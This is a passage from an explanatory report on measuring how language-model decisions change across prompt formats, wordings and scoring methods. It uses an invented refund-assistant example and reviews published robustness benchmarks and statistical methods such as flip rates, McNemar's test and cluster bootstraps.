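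Another 15 pairs keep the correct action fixed and vary only the dialect. The researchers trained simple classifiers on fragments of the cases to see whether the correct action could be guessed without reading the whole case. On the group that contained the dialect pairs, a classifier that used only the customer's request scored 73.3%, above the permitted maximum of 41.7%, because certain words gave away the answer. A model could pick the correct action in both dialects by relying on those words instead of applying the policy, so its consistency would not show that it understood the policy. Han and colleagues base no claims on these pairs, which are also so few that one pair moves the score by 6.7 points.

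They ran this check after choosing the cases, and recommend that future versions run it before sealing. The retailer could blank out the price, date and condition in its emails and train a simple classifier on the remaining text. If the classifier predicts the correct decision much more accurately than always guessing the most common one, the writers have probably used a recognisable tone for the requests that should be denied.

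Strict checking can also make a test easier. When Han and colleagues had different models rewrite the same 300 scenarios for public release, 52 scenarios failed the checks in at least one version. Only 38% of the scenarios that required several tools passed every check, compared with about nine in ten of most other kinds. On the original text, models had scored 3.9 points higher on the remaining scenarios than on the full set. Testers should therefore report what they discarded, and compare each rewritten case with its original instead of comparing the average scores of two different sets.

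### Six kinds of change

A tester can alter a case in at least six ways, and each can accidentally alter the correct decision.

| Kind of change | Refund example | How the correct decision can change |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Form fields become a paragraph | A date loses the label "Delivered" and could be the order date |
| Wording and register | A terse request becomes a chatty one | "Barely used" replaces "unused" |
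| Order of information | The delivery date moves to the last line | "It came a week later" now refers to a different event |
| Irrelevant detail | The customer complains about the courier | The complaint mentions damage, which another rule covers |
| Question type | "Approve, deny or escalate?" becomes "Is a refund due?" | A yes-or-no question leaves no room to escalate |
| Answer format | One word becomes a paragraph or a JSON field | A paragraph can approve part of a refund, which one word could not |

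The wording edits in FLUKE range from misspellings and passive sentences to Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. How much an edit matters depends heavily on the task. Otmakhova and colleagues measured how often each edit switched a model's answer between right and wrong. Changing active sentences to passive ones did this on 26.3% of pronoun questions for GPT-4o and 9.5% for GPT-5. On school mathematics problems, the same edit did so in 2% of cases for GPT-4o and 1% for GPT-5. Each figure comes from about 100 cases, so differences of a point or two mean little.

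Fluent rewording generally affected the models more than typos and stray punctuation did, which is another reason for the retailer to base its edits on real customer emails.

### When to change one thing and when to combine changes

Turning a form into an email changes both layout and wording. If decisions flip, testers can separate the two effects by adding an intermediate version that runs the form's entries together in a paragraph without rewording them. A flip in that version points to layout, while a flip only in the email points to wording.

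Han and colleagues describe how close they came to blaming the wrong change. In their first comparison, a model chose the correct action in 85.3% of cases when it wrote its choice as a JSON object, but in only 70.7% when it gave a one-letter code. The answer format seemed to be worth 15 points. However, they had let the model reason in writing before it answered only in the JSON condition. They then ran all four combinations, a *crossed* or *factorial* design:

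| | JSON object | One-letter code |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Written reasoning | 85.3% | 88.0% |

Without reasoning, the two formats scored the same, so reasoning accounted for the apparent effect of the format. Even the small gap in the bottom row may come from scoring, because the scoring program could not read 9 of the 300 JSON replies and counted them as errors.

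A crossed design can also reveal an *interaction*, in which the effect of one change depends on another. Let *e*₀₀ be the assistant's error rate on forms with one-word replies, *e*₁₀ its rate on emails with one-word replies, *e*₀₁ its rate on forms with paragraph replies, and *e*₁₁ its rate on emails with paragraph replies. The interaction is

I = (*e*₁₁ − *e*₀₁) − (*e*₁₀ − *e*₀₀).

Suppose the first three error rates are 2%, 4% and 3%. Emails alone add 2 points and paragraph replies alone add 1, so we would expect an error rate of about 5% with both. If *e*₁₁ is 15%, the interaction is 10 points, and testers who made only one change at a time would have missed most of the increase in errors.

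The number of combinations grows quickly as changes are added. Six changes, each present or absent, give 2⁶ = 64 versions of every request. An interaction is also harder to measure than a single effect, because it combines the random errors of four rates instead of two. It makes sense to start with single changes and cross only those that will occur together in use. The retailer plans to accept emails and reply in paragraphs, so those two changes are worth testing together.

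However, some changes can't be made alone. Han and colleagues tried to vary the answer format while keeping the model's reasoning constant. The model reasoned for a median of 280 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) when asked for just the name of an action, and 964 when given no instruction about the answer. Because the answer format also changed the reasoning, Han and colleagues treat the effect of format in the bottom row of the table as unresolved.

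An effect may also depend on one particular wording. On the 89 cases that required a single tool, the model without written reasoning chose correctly 12.4 points more often with the letter code than with JSON (95% interval 4.5 to 20.2). In the rewritten public version, the advantage was only 2.6 points (interval −5.3 to 10.5). The missing scenarios don't explain the drop, because the original text of the remaining scenarios still showed a 10.5-point advantage. This is a good reason for the retailer to write at least two emails per request before drawing conclusions about emails in general.

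### Three small changes to standard exams

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) created the Generalization Stress Test by making three changes to well-known tests. They lengthened the answer options and changed the question type in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans many subjects. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they replaced nouns that had no bearing on the answer. Their paper, *Stress Testing Generalization*, has a later conference version titled *Large Language Models Badly Generalize*.

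| Test version | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original options | 60.3% | 85.4% | 78.8% | 85.2% |
| MMLU, correct option longer | 89.0% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 89.7% |
| MMLU, one wrong option longer | 36.3% | 75.6% | 70.6% | 83.3% |
| MMLU, multiple choice (separate run) | 58.8% | 84.0% | 78.4% | 84.7% |
| MMLU, true-or-false pairs | 30.3% | 69.1% | 63.5% | 59.5% |
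| GSM8K, original nouns | 62.5% | 92.3% | 80.8% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K, new nouns | 54.9% | 81.9% | 74.2% | 79.5% |

For the length test, GPT-4o wrote longer versions of the options, with instructions not to hint at the answer. "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". The smallest model in the table had a strong tendency to pick the longer option. Zhao and colleagues write in their summary that its score drops from 89 to 36, but that compares the version that favours the right option with the version that favours a wrong one. Compared with its score on the original questions, the drop is 24 points. GPT-4o lost only 1.9 points.

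One of 100 lengthened questions checked by hand had changed in meaning. With a sample that small, the true defect rate could be as high as about 5%. Faulty rewrites could therefore explain much of GPT-4o's small loss, but not the smallest model's 24-point loss.

Replacing irrelevant nouns lowered every model's score by 3 to 10 points. Zhao and colleagues also report larger losses when the new words were further in meaning from the old ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy was 82.0% with close substitutes and 78.1% with more distant ones. But the instructions for the more distant substitutes also called for new verbs, so the nouns weren't the only thing that changed.

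All these models date from 2024, and the study leaves out models that reason at length before answering. Newer models may be much less sensitive to some of these changes. Swapping names and cultural references in mathematics problems, as Otmakhova and colleagues did, affected 5% of cases for GPT-4o and 1% for GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues' scores are useful evidence that such weaknesses can occur, but not much help in estimating how common they are in current systems.

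Some of GPT-4o's 25-point loss on the true-or-false version may reflect a harder task rather than trouble with the format itself. This version turns each question into two statements, one with the correct option and one with a randomly chosen wrong option, and gives credit only if the model judges both correctly. Blind guessing earns 25% both here and on a four-option question, but the true-or-false version can still be harder. Multiple choice only requires picking the best option, while true-or-false requires deciding whether each option is good enough to call true. A model might rate the correct option highest and still judge both statements true, in which case it would get the multiple-choice question right but fail the pair.

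### When a new format becomes a new task

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, raise the same problem in medicine. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, had already proposed a similar technique for separating reasoning from memorisation.

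All six models did worse on the altered questions, even though the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost 18, 23 and 25 correct answers, but the paper's text and table differ on which model had which loss. In a news report, *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, Dolan (2025) writes that performance sometimes fell by more than half, but the largest fall in the paper was 47%, for Llama.

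Bedi and colleagues argue that the edit leaves the clinical reasoning behind each question unchanged, so a model that truly reasons should score the same. Lower scores would then suggest that models match familiar patterns. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the edit changing only the format.

One of the paper's examples concerns a newborn whose foot turns inward, a condition that usually resolves on its own. The original answer is "Reassurance". A test-taker who leans towards reassurance can choose it without deciding whether the other options are unacceptable or merely worse. After the edit, the test-taker must reject every remaining option outright. Let *s*ᵢ be how well option *i* fits the case, *c* the correct option and *t* the lowest score that would make an option acceptable. The original question requires only *s*_c > *s*ᵢ for every wrong option, while the altered one requires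 *s*ᵢ < *t* for every wrong option. A test-taker can meet the first condition and fail the second, particularly when a question asks for the "most appropriate" next step and several steps are defensible.

The clinician's check suggests that this is a real problem. In 32 of the 100 questions, the new option was not the correct answer, so the edit had changed more than the format. The check makes the labels on the other 68 more trustworthy, but the two versions may still differ in difficulty.

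A useful rule is that a change affects only the format if someone who has reached the correct decision could express it in the new version without further judgement. For example, someone who has decided to approve a refund can write "approve" in a JSON field without reconsidering the case. But if they prefer reassurance for the newborn, they still have to decide whether any of the listed treatments would also be acceptable.

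Testers could help separate the explanations with a further control that replaces a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and leaves the correct one in the list. If accuracy fell there too, the unfamiliar phrase would be part of the cause. If it fell only when the phrase replaced the correct option, the difficulty would be in rejecting all the other options. Bedi and colleagues report no such control, and they acknowledge that their sample is small.

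The result still matters for medical use, because real patients don't come with a list of options that includes the correct treatment. A model that recommends an unsuitable treatment when no suitable one is available has a serious fault, whatever the cause. The retailer could run a similar test by removing "escalate" from the permitted replies for a $600 purchase and adding "none of these". If the assistant approves the refund, it has failed to reject the bad options, and the retailer should record that separately from any trouble with emails.

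## Measuring whether decisions hold across formats

Once the assistant has decided every frozen case, the retailer has a table with a row for each request and a column for each format. Column averages can hide decisions that flip between formats, so the retailer also has to compare the decisions within each row.

### Accuracy, flips and the worst format

Let *d*ᵢ(*f*) be the assistant's decision on request *i* in format *f*, *g*ᵢ the gold label and *n* the number of requests. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Accuracy in format *f* is

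A(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*d*ᵢ(*f*) = *g*ᵢ],

and the flip rate between formats *f* and *f*′ is

F(*f*, *f*′) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*d*ᵢ(*f*) ≠ *d*ᵢ(*f*′)].

With several formats, testers can also report the *range*, which is the highest A(*f*) minus the lowest, and the *worst-format accuracy*, which is the lowest A(*f*). Worst-format accuracy matters most to a retailer that can't control how its customers write.

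The accuracy gap between two formats is never larger than their flip rate, because a request can affect the gap only if its decision changes. The gap can be much smaller, because newly correct decisions offset newly wrong ones. Measuring the flip rate requires no gold labels, so the retailer can use requests that nobody has judged.

### A worked example with 200 requests

The counts in this example are invented. The assistant decides 200 requests as forms and again as emails:

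| | Email right | Email wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Form right** | 150 | 20 |
| **Form wrong** | 14 | 16 |

Of the 16 requests that the assistant gets wrong in both formats, 6 get a different wrong decision in each. For example, the assistant might deny a refund on a $600 camera when the request is a form and approve it when the request is an email, although under the policy it should send the case to a clerk.

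Accuracy is 170/200 = 85% on forms and 164/200 = 82% on emails. The flip rate is (20 + 14 + 6)/200 = 20%, so one request in five got a different decision when the format changed. The similar accuracy averages hide these changes.

To judge whether the 3-point fall in accuracy could be chance, testers should use a *paired* analysis, which compares each request with itself. McNemar's test is the usual choice for right-or-wrong outcomes. It ignores the 166 requests that were right both times or wrong both times, because they don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the format made no difference to accuracy, each of the other 34 would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, like 34 tosses of a fair coin. The exact two-sided p-value is

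*p* = 2 × P(X ≤ 14), where X ~ Binomial(34, ½),

or about 0.39. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would therefore happen about 39% of the time by chance. That doesn't prove that the formats are equally accurate. An approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 2.7.

McNemar's test also can't show that decisions are stable, because it measures only whether more decisions changed in one direction than in the other. If 17 requests had changed in each direction, *p* would be 1, even though just as many decisions would have flipped.

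Published flip rates also need care because researchers count different things. Romanou and colleagues record only whether each answer is right, which would leave out the six changes from one wrong answer to another and give 17% here. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) counts only the cases that a model first got right and then got wrong, which would give 20/170, or 12%.

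### Separating the format from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same email may get two different decisions on two runs. Suppose the retailer runs each format twice and finds that 12 of the 200 decisions (6%) differ between identical runs of the forms, and 12 between identical runs of the emails. Let R(*f*) be this repeat-run flip rate for format *f*. The *excess flip rate* is

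E = F(*f*, *f*′) − ½[R(*f*) + R(*f*′)],

which is 20% − 6% = 14 points. Even if none of the requests that changed between two runs of the forms were among the 40 that changed between formats, McNemar's test on 40 against 12 would give *p* < 0.001. So the email format has no clear effect on accuracy in this example, but it clearly affects which customers get refunds.

The formula averages both formats' repeat-run rates for a reason. For one request, let *p*_d be the probability that the assistant makes decision *d* on the form and *q*_d the probability that it makes that decision on the email. Two form runs disagree with probability 1 − Σ*p*_d², two email runs with probability 1 − Σ*q*_d², and a form run and an email run with probability 1 − Σ*p*_d*q*_d. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

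E = ½ Σ_d (*p*_d − *q*_d)²,

which is zero only when the format leaves every probability unchanged. Rerunning the forms alone could hide a real effect. An assistant that tossed a coin on every form and approved every email would flip on 50% of requests between formats, but also on 50% between two runs of the forms.

Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, separated the two kinds of variation with a method from factory quality control. In a factory, several inspectors measure the same parts repeatedly, which distinguishes error in the measuring tool from differences between inspectors. In this study, descriptions of 391 simulated disaster victims replaced the parts, and nine prompts written by disaster physicians replaced the inspectors. GPT-4 sorted each victim ten times with each prompt, for 35,190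 attempts in all. It assigned victims to one of four colour-coded priority groups under the START protocol, a simple flowchart for emergency responders.

Franc and colleagues numbered the colours from 1 to 4 and measured how far apart the decisions on each victim were. Differences between repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 14% of the total variation, and differences between prompts accounted for about 4%. Most of the rest came from real differences between victims. All ten runs agreed in only 49.3% of the combinations of prompt and victim.

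Accuracy ranged from 46.7% with the worst prompt to 72.0% with the best, even though the choice of prompt looks unimportant from those shares. The two results are compatible because random variation between runs largely cancels out in an average over 391 victims, while a prompt that pushes many decisions in the same direction shifts the average. A retailer that looked only at single decisions could therefore underestimate the effect of a format on its total refunds. The nine prompts were written independently, so they differed in more than format.

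The prompt with the most consistent runs had the second-lowest accuracy, at 54.4%. Consistency alone is clearly a poor reason to choose a prompt.

The GPT-4 model in that study dates from 2023, but single-run scores also overstate the reliability of newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, in families of four related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated runs and related questions. Some of that fall is arithmetic, since four independent attempts with a 97% chance each would all succeed only 89% of the time. The related questions also differ in more than format, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of format. These figures may date quickly, since Google's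 *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models had made significant progress on the test in the previous six months.

### Why versions of one request form a cluster

If the retailer writes each of its 200 requests in five formats, it gets 1,000 decisions about only 200 requests. The five decisions about each request are related, because a request with confusing facts is likely to cause errors in every format. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*, and an analysis that treats the decisions in a cluster as unrelated will make the overall accuracy look more certain than it is.

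For clusters of *m* versions whose correctness has correlation ρ, the variance of the overall accuracy is larger than it would be for unrelated cases by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

In the invented example, ρ is about 0.39. The 400 decisions therefore measure overall accuracy about as precisely as 290 unrelated decisions would. With five versions per request and the same correlation, 1,000 decisions would measure it about as precisely as 390 unrelated ones.

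A *cluster bootstrap* deals with this. The tester draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all versions and runs of each request together, then recalculates the flip rate or accuracy. The tester repeats this several thousand times and reports the interval containing the middle 95% of the results.

Clustering helps when comparing two formats, because hard requests affect both sides. In the example, the interval for the accuracy change extends 5.7 points either side of the estimate. It would have extended 7.3 points if the forms and emails had come from different customers.

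For the same reason, developers who divide their cases into one set for repairs and another for a final test should put all versions of a request in the same set. Otherwise they could repair the assistant on Dana's email and then test it on Dana's form.

### Summarising many formats

Twenty formats give 190 pairs, so researchers often report a range instead of every pair. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced an early example, FormatSpread, which estimates the spread of a model's performance across plausible prompt formats. Romanou and colleagues cite that work as showing that changes as small as capitalisation, spacing or separators can significantly affect performance.

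*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measures the range of a model's accuracy on a task across wrappers, which are templates that surround a question and include instructions for answering it. The index, FSI, is the model's accuracy under its best wrapper minus its accuracy under its worst. PSI is the same range for the share of answers that the scoring program can read. nFSI divides FSI by the model's average accuracy across wrappers, so a 10-point range counts for more in a model that averages 20% than in one that averages 80%.

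The study covered four models, seven question-answering tasks and five wrappers, with 200 questions per task and five runs of each question. Wrappers differ in length, which might affect accuracy, so Mehta padded the prompts with blank space to make their lengths similar. Averaged over tasks, FSI was 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.763 for Phi-4. Much of Phi-4's range of 76 percentage points was due to answers that the scoring program could not read. The models are older and fairly small by current standards, so the large differences between them matter more than the individual scores.

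Chance widens the range between the best and worst formats, because the best and worst results are partly the luckiest and unluckiest ones. Suppose an assistant were 85% accurate in all of ten formats, and the retailer tested each format on a separate set of 200 requests. Chance alone would produce an average range of about 8 points. Using the same requests in every format reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and adding formats makes it worse. Ranges are therefore comparable only between tests with similar numbers of formats and cases. To estimate how bad its worst format really is, a retailer can identify that format on one half of the requests and measure its accuracy on the other half.

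### Separating brittleness from difficulty

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions simply being harder. They edited questions in four ways: changing words (with typos, for example), padding the prompt with extra characters, adding context such as a persona, and paraphrasing. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y over all questions and versions splits into two parts:

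Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance of the questions' average scores, and V_prompt is the average variance in scores among versions of the same question. A question adds nothing to V_prompt if the model gets every version right or every version wrong. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by the sum of V_item and V_prompt.

In the invented refund test, the 34 requests that were right in one format and wrong in the other each have a variance of ¼, and the others have none, so V_prompt is (34/200) × ¼ = 0.0425. Overall accuracy is 83.5%, so the total variance is 0.835 × 0.165 = 0.138. The brittleness score is 0.0425 / 0.138, or about 31%.

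Across the benchmarks, edits accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters), and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This share can be high even when few answers change. Suppose an assistant gets 196 of 200 requests right in both formats and the other 4 right in only one. Its flip rate is 2%, but its brittleness score is 51%, because its few errors are all on requests it gets right in the other format. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high brittleness scores of two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, where many models may already be about equally competent. They describe V_prompt as an upper bound because it also includes ordinary randomness between runs.

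The kind of edit mattered a great deal. The most damaging padding lowered accuracy by an average of 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but by 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 with three word-level edits, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of comparisons. Two models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance, so rank correlations are more informative. Under the worst padding, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt had no worked examples, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 when the edit split words or added spaces around punctuation.

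Some of the word-level losses may come from faulty edits. GPT-5, acting as a judge, flagged 5 of 2,400 edited questions as having lost crucial information. Human annotators agreed with the judge 94% of the time. Because the judge flagged so few questions, most of the disagreements were probably over edits that it passed but a person considered harmful. If so, the share of damaged questions could be several percent, which is large compared with Claude Opus 4.5's 6.5-point loss from word-level edits.

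### When a low flip rate is misleading

An assistant that approves every request never flips, even though it ignores the facts. This fault is harder to notice when it affects only one format. Suppose 90% of requests deserve approval, and the assistant decides them all correctly when they arrive as forms but approves them all when they arrive as emails. Its flip rate is only 10%, and its accuracy on emails is 90%.

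Shen and colleagues believe they found something similar in medicine. They gave seven models clean descriptions of patients and then harder versions with complications such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or a patient whose account contradicts the test results. On the contradiction cases, GPT-5 reversed 9 of the 33 decisions it had first got right, a flip rate of 27%. A compressed version of Qwen3-32B reversed 2 of 38, or 5%.

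They argue that the compressed model looks stable only because it misses information that should affect its decisions. They compare this to advanced cirrhosis, when liver enzymes in the blood can return to normal because too little liver tissue is left to release them. Their main evidence is an index of how well a model extracts relevant facts, which rewards complete and accurate answers and penalises long ones. On patient histories full of irrelevant detail, the compressed model scored 1.06 and the larger Qwen3-Max scored 4.01.

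The warning is sound, but the evidence that it applies to this model is weak. The index and the flip rate come from different cases. On the contradiction cases, the compressed model was right in 37 of 40 difficult versions, compared with 29 for GPT-5, which is hard to explain if the compressed model had registered nothing. The index is also hard to interpret, because the published formula can't give a value above about 3.3, while the published averages reach 6.53. The researchers presumably multiplied it by a factor they don't mention.

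One of their significance tests also has a problem. For a medically trained version of a smaller Qwen model, they report *p* = 0.00049 as confirmation that contradictions caused its reversals. But 14 of the model's decisions went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, which gives an exact McNemar *p* of about 0.12. The published value would result from 12 changes in one direction and none in the other. This model reversed a correct decision in 12 cases where another model, DeepSeek, stayed correct, so the published value seems to describe the difference between the two models rather than the effect of contradictions on one.

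The compressed model may still have got its 37 cases right without reading them carefully. Shen and colleagues print excerpts from the clean and difficult versions of one contradiction case, and the correct answer to both is that the patient's account conflicts with the symptoms. If most of the 40 cases are like this, a model that always reported a conflict would score almost perfectly. Control cases in which the patient's account agrees with the findings would reveal such a model, because the correct answer would be different.

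The retailer can use controls in the same way. Suppose it takes 100 requests that deserve approval and writes a control for each by moving the delivery back to 45 days before the request. Three invented assistants might produce these results:

| Assistant | Decision flips between form and email | Decision changes when the delivery date changes |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy | 2% | 96% |
| Approves nearly everything | 2% | 3% |
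| Approves or denies at random | 50% | 50% |

The first two assistants have the same flip rate and differ only in their results on the controls. The retailer should run the controls in both formats. If the earlier delivery date changes 96% of decisions on forms but only 60% on emails, the assistant is missing something in the emails, even if it approves nearly all the original requests in both formats.

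## Finding out why a decision changed

In the invented test of 200 requests, the refund assistant decided 20 correctly when they were written as forms but wrongly when they were written as emails. A decision can be marked wrong for at least five reasons, which need different fixes, so the 20 may not all be failures to cope with emails. The table divides them by reason, again with invented counts.

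| Explanation | Refund example | Check | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring program can't find a decision | The assistant wraps its JSON in a code block, which the program can't read | Read the raw reply | 4 |
| The scoring program finds the wrong decision | It takes the first decision word, which is "deny" in "no grounds to deny" | Rescore the same reply | 3 |
| The gold label is wrong or disputed | The rewritten email mentions a crushed box, so a clerk should decide | Have an expert decide the case blind | 2 |
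| The assistant misreads the case | It mistakes the date of a complaint for the delivery date | Ask for the delivery date separately | 7 |
| The assistant reads the case correctly and chooses badly | It knows the camera cost $600 but approves the refund anyway | Ask for all the decisive facts and compare them with the decision | 4 |

Testers should first rule out ordinary variation between runs. A further check changes only the answer format, to show whether it affects the decision. Testers should leave questions about facts until last, because asking what the assistant misread is useful only once they know its decision was wrong.

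### Reading the raw replies

For each case, testers need the full prompt, the reply, the decision the scoring program extracted and the gold label. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call the systematic study of such records *log analysis*. They advise testers to turn a loose question such as "why did it fail?" into written criteria, and then to compare the resulting classifications with human judgements on records not used to draft the criteria.

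Reading a model's raw replies can show the reason for a surprising score within minutes. In the experiment behind the Format Sensitivity Index, Mehta asked the model Phi-4 to reply with only a JSON object, but it began 85.3% of its replies with the marks that open a code block. The scoring program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of replies, and accuracy was 0.7%.

Mehta found a similar pattern across all 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper. Accuracy and parseability, the share of replies from which the program can extract an answer, had a correlation of 0.825. Strong models and easy tasks might raise both, so Mehta fitted the equation

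A = βP + α_m + γ_t + δ_f + ε,

where A is accuracy, P is parseability, α_m, γ_t and δ_f are constants for each model, task and wrapper, and ε is the remaining error. The estimate of β was 0.819, so 10 more points of parseability went with about 8 more points of accuracy. Parseability accounted for 82% of the variation in accuracy that the constants left unexplained.

The program marks every unreadable reply wrong, so accuracy can't exceed parseability, which explains part of the link between them. The result shows where the models lost points, but it doesn't show that their unreadable replies contained correct answers. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which may have cut some off before the answer.

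A scorer can also find an answer and still mark it incorrectly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of missed answers and incorrect marks separately for 36 open-weight models. They compared a rule-based scorer with labels from a large language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. Rule-based scoring lowered Llama-3 70B's accuracy on mathematics by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the scorer couldn't find the answer. It lowered Gemma-3 27B's accuracy on questions about a passage by 28.7 points, because the scorer found the answers but didn't recognise them as correct, often because they were too wordy.

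### Is format sensitivity mostly a scoring error?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a *judge*. The conventional methods either matched the text of an answer or ignored the written answer and compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. The judge was a second language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and marked the reply right or wrong.

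Under conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open-weight models was 0.30 under conventional scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were about equally consistent under both methods, so a carefully written scoring program may be enough.

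This is strong evidence about average accuracy but weaker evidence about individual decisions. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Only 73% of the questions got the same mark, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, only 52% did. Hua and colleagues consider these rates high, and an answer does have more chances to change under 12 templates than under two. Still, correctness changed for about a quarter of the questions, even though people did the marking. The averages stayed steady because gains and losses largely offset each other, as they can in the refund test.

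A judge can also add variation. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, then subtracted the disagreement each judge showed when the instruction stayed the same. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement on all four tasks, most when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5. Those judges had no correct answer to compare with, so their task was harder than the one Hua and colleagues set. The retailer probably doesn't need a judge, because there are only three possible decisions. It can write a program that accepts sensible variants and have a person check a sample of the results.

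### When a format failure is a system failure

Lenient scoring can hide a failure that matters in use. If the retailer's payment software accepts only a bare JSON object, the customer gets no refund when the assistant puts its approval in a code block. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026) studied models that direct requests within a larger software system. Of 15,552 requests, 642 failed, and in 623 of those failures the model produced JSON that was unreadable or broke the required structure.

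Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not distort measurements of knowledge or reasoning. Testers can address both concerns by reporting a strict score and a lenient one. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses strict scores for its main results and lenient ones only to work out why replies failed. It treats one model's unreadable answers as a deployment weakness, without concluding that the model reasoned badly.

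In the refund test, correcting the scoring program's three misreadings raises strict accuracy on emails from 82% to 83.5%. If the four replies in code blocks also contain the right decisions, lenient accuracy is 85.5%, and format failures account for the 2-point difference. The retailer might recover those points without changing how the assistant applies the policy. Mehta notes that some software can force a model's output into a required structure as the model writes it, although the study did not test this.

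To find out whether another answer format would have led to a different decision, which rescoring can't show, the retailer can send the same email again and ask for one word instead of JSON. If the assistant decides correctly in repeated runs, the JSON requirement contributed to the error. Testers should also record how long the assistant reasons in each format, since Han and colleagues found that the format can change that too.

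These checks won't explain every failure. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reviewed 251 cases in which models got the separate facts right but failed a question that combined them. In 70 cases, the problem was the scoring or the form of the reply. The other 181 were genuine errors, and nearly half of those involved confusion about the order of events or the limits of a time interval.

### When the gold label is wrong

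Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks that, like the refund test, ask whether a system applies written rules correctly. They found faults in both the reference answers and the scoring programs:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench SARA | The scorer deletes decimal points, so $259,487.13 becomes 25,948,713. It also rejects zero when zero is correct | After correction, accepted answers rise from 8–9 to 87–91 out of 96 |
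| RuleArena Tax | The reference program leaves a subtotal negative where the tax form requires zero | 27 of 300 reference answers change, and each model gains 15 to 25 accepted answers |
| ConditionalQA | The scorer leaves missing answers out of the average | Counting them as wrong lowers two models' scores by 4.4 and 10.8 points and reverses their order |
| PolicyGuardBench | 279 groups of identical inputs have conflicting labels | No system that relies on the input alone can match every label |
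| WorkArena++ | A task allows at most an hour between appointments, but the checker allows 24 | The checker accepts schedules that break the rule |

For the first three benchmarks, Xiao and Cai rescored saved replies from three models, so the models' behaviour can't explain the changes. In one tax case, the form requires subtracting 8,192 from 7,102 and entering zero if the result is negative. The reference program kept the −1,090 and calculated a refund of $387 instead of the correct tax bill of $703.

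A correct final answer can hide faults too. Xiao and Cai examined a reference program from *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over legal and policy rules. The program counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer, but the two mistakes cancelled out, so the final answer was still correct. The retailer should therefore check the rules inside any program it uses to compute gold labels, as well as the labels themselves.

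Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks deliberately and read only selected cases closely, so their results give no error rate for such benchmarks in general. They also interpreted the policies with help from language models but not from experts in the relevant fields.

For the refund test, an experienced clerk should decide each disputed email without seeing the gold label or the assistant's decision. Otherwise the clerk may defend one of them. The sample should include emails that the assistant apparently got right, because a review of its errors alone can only raise its score. In the tax rescoring, one answer lost credit after the correction because it had matched the faulty reference.

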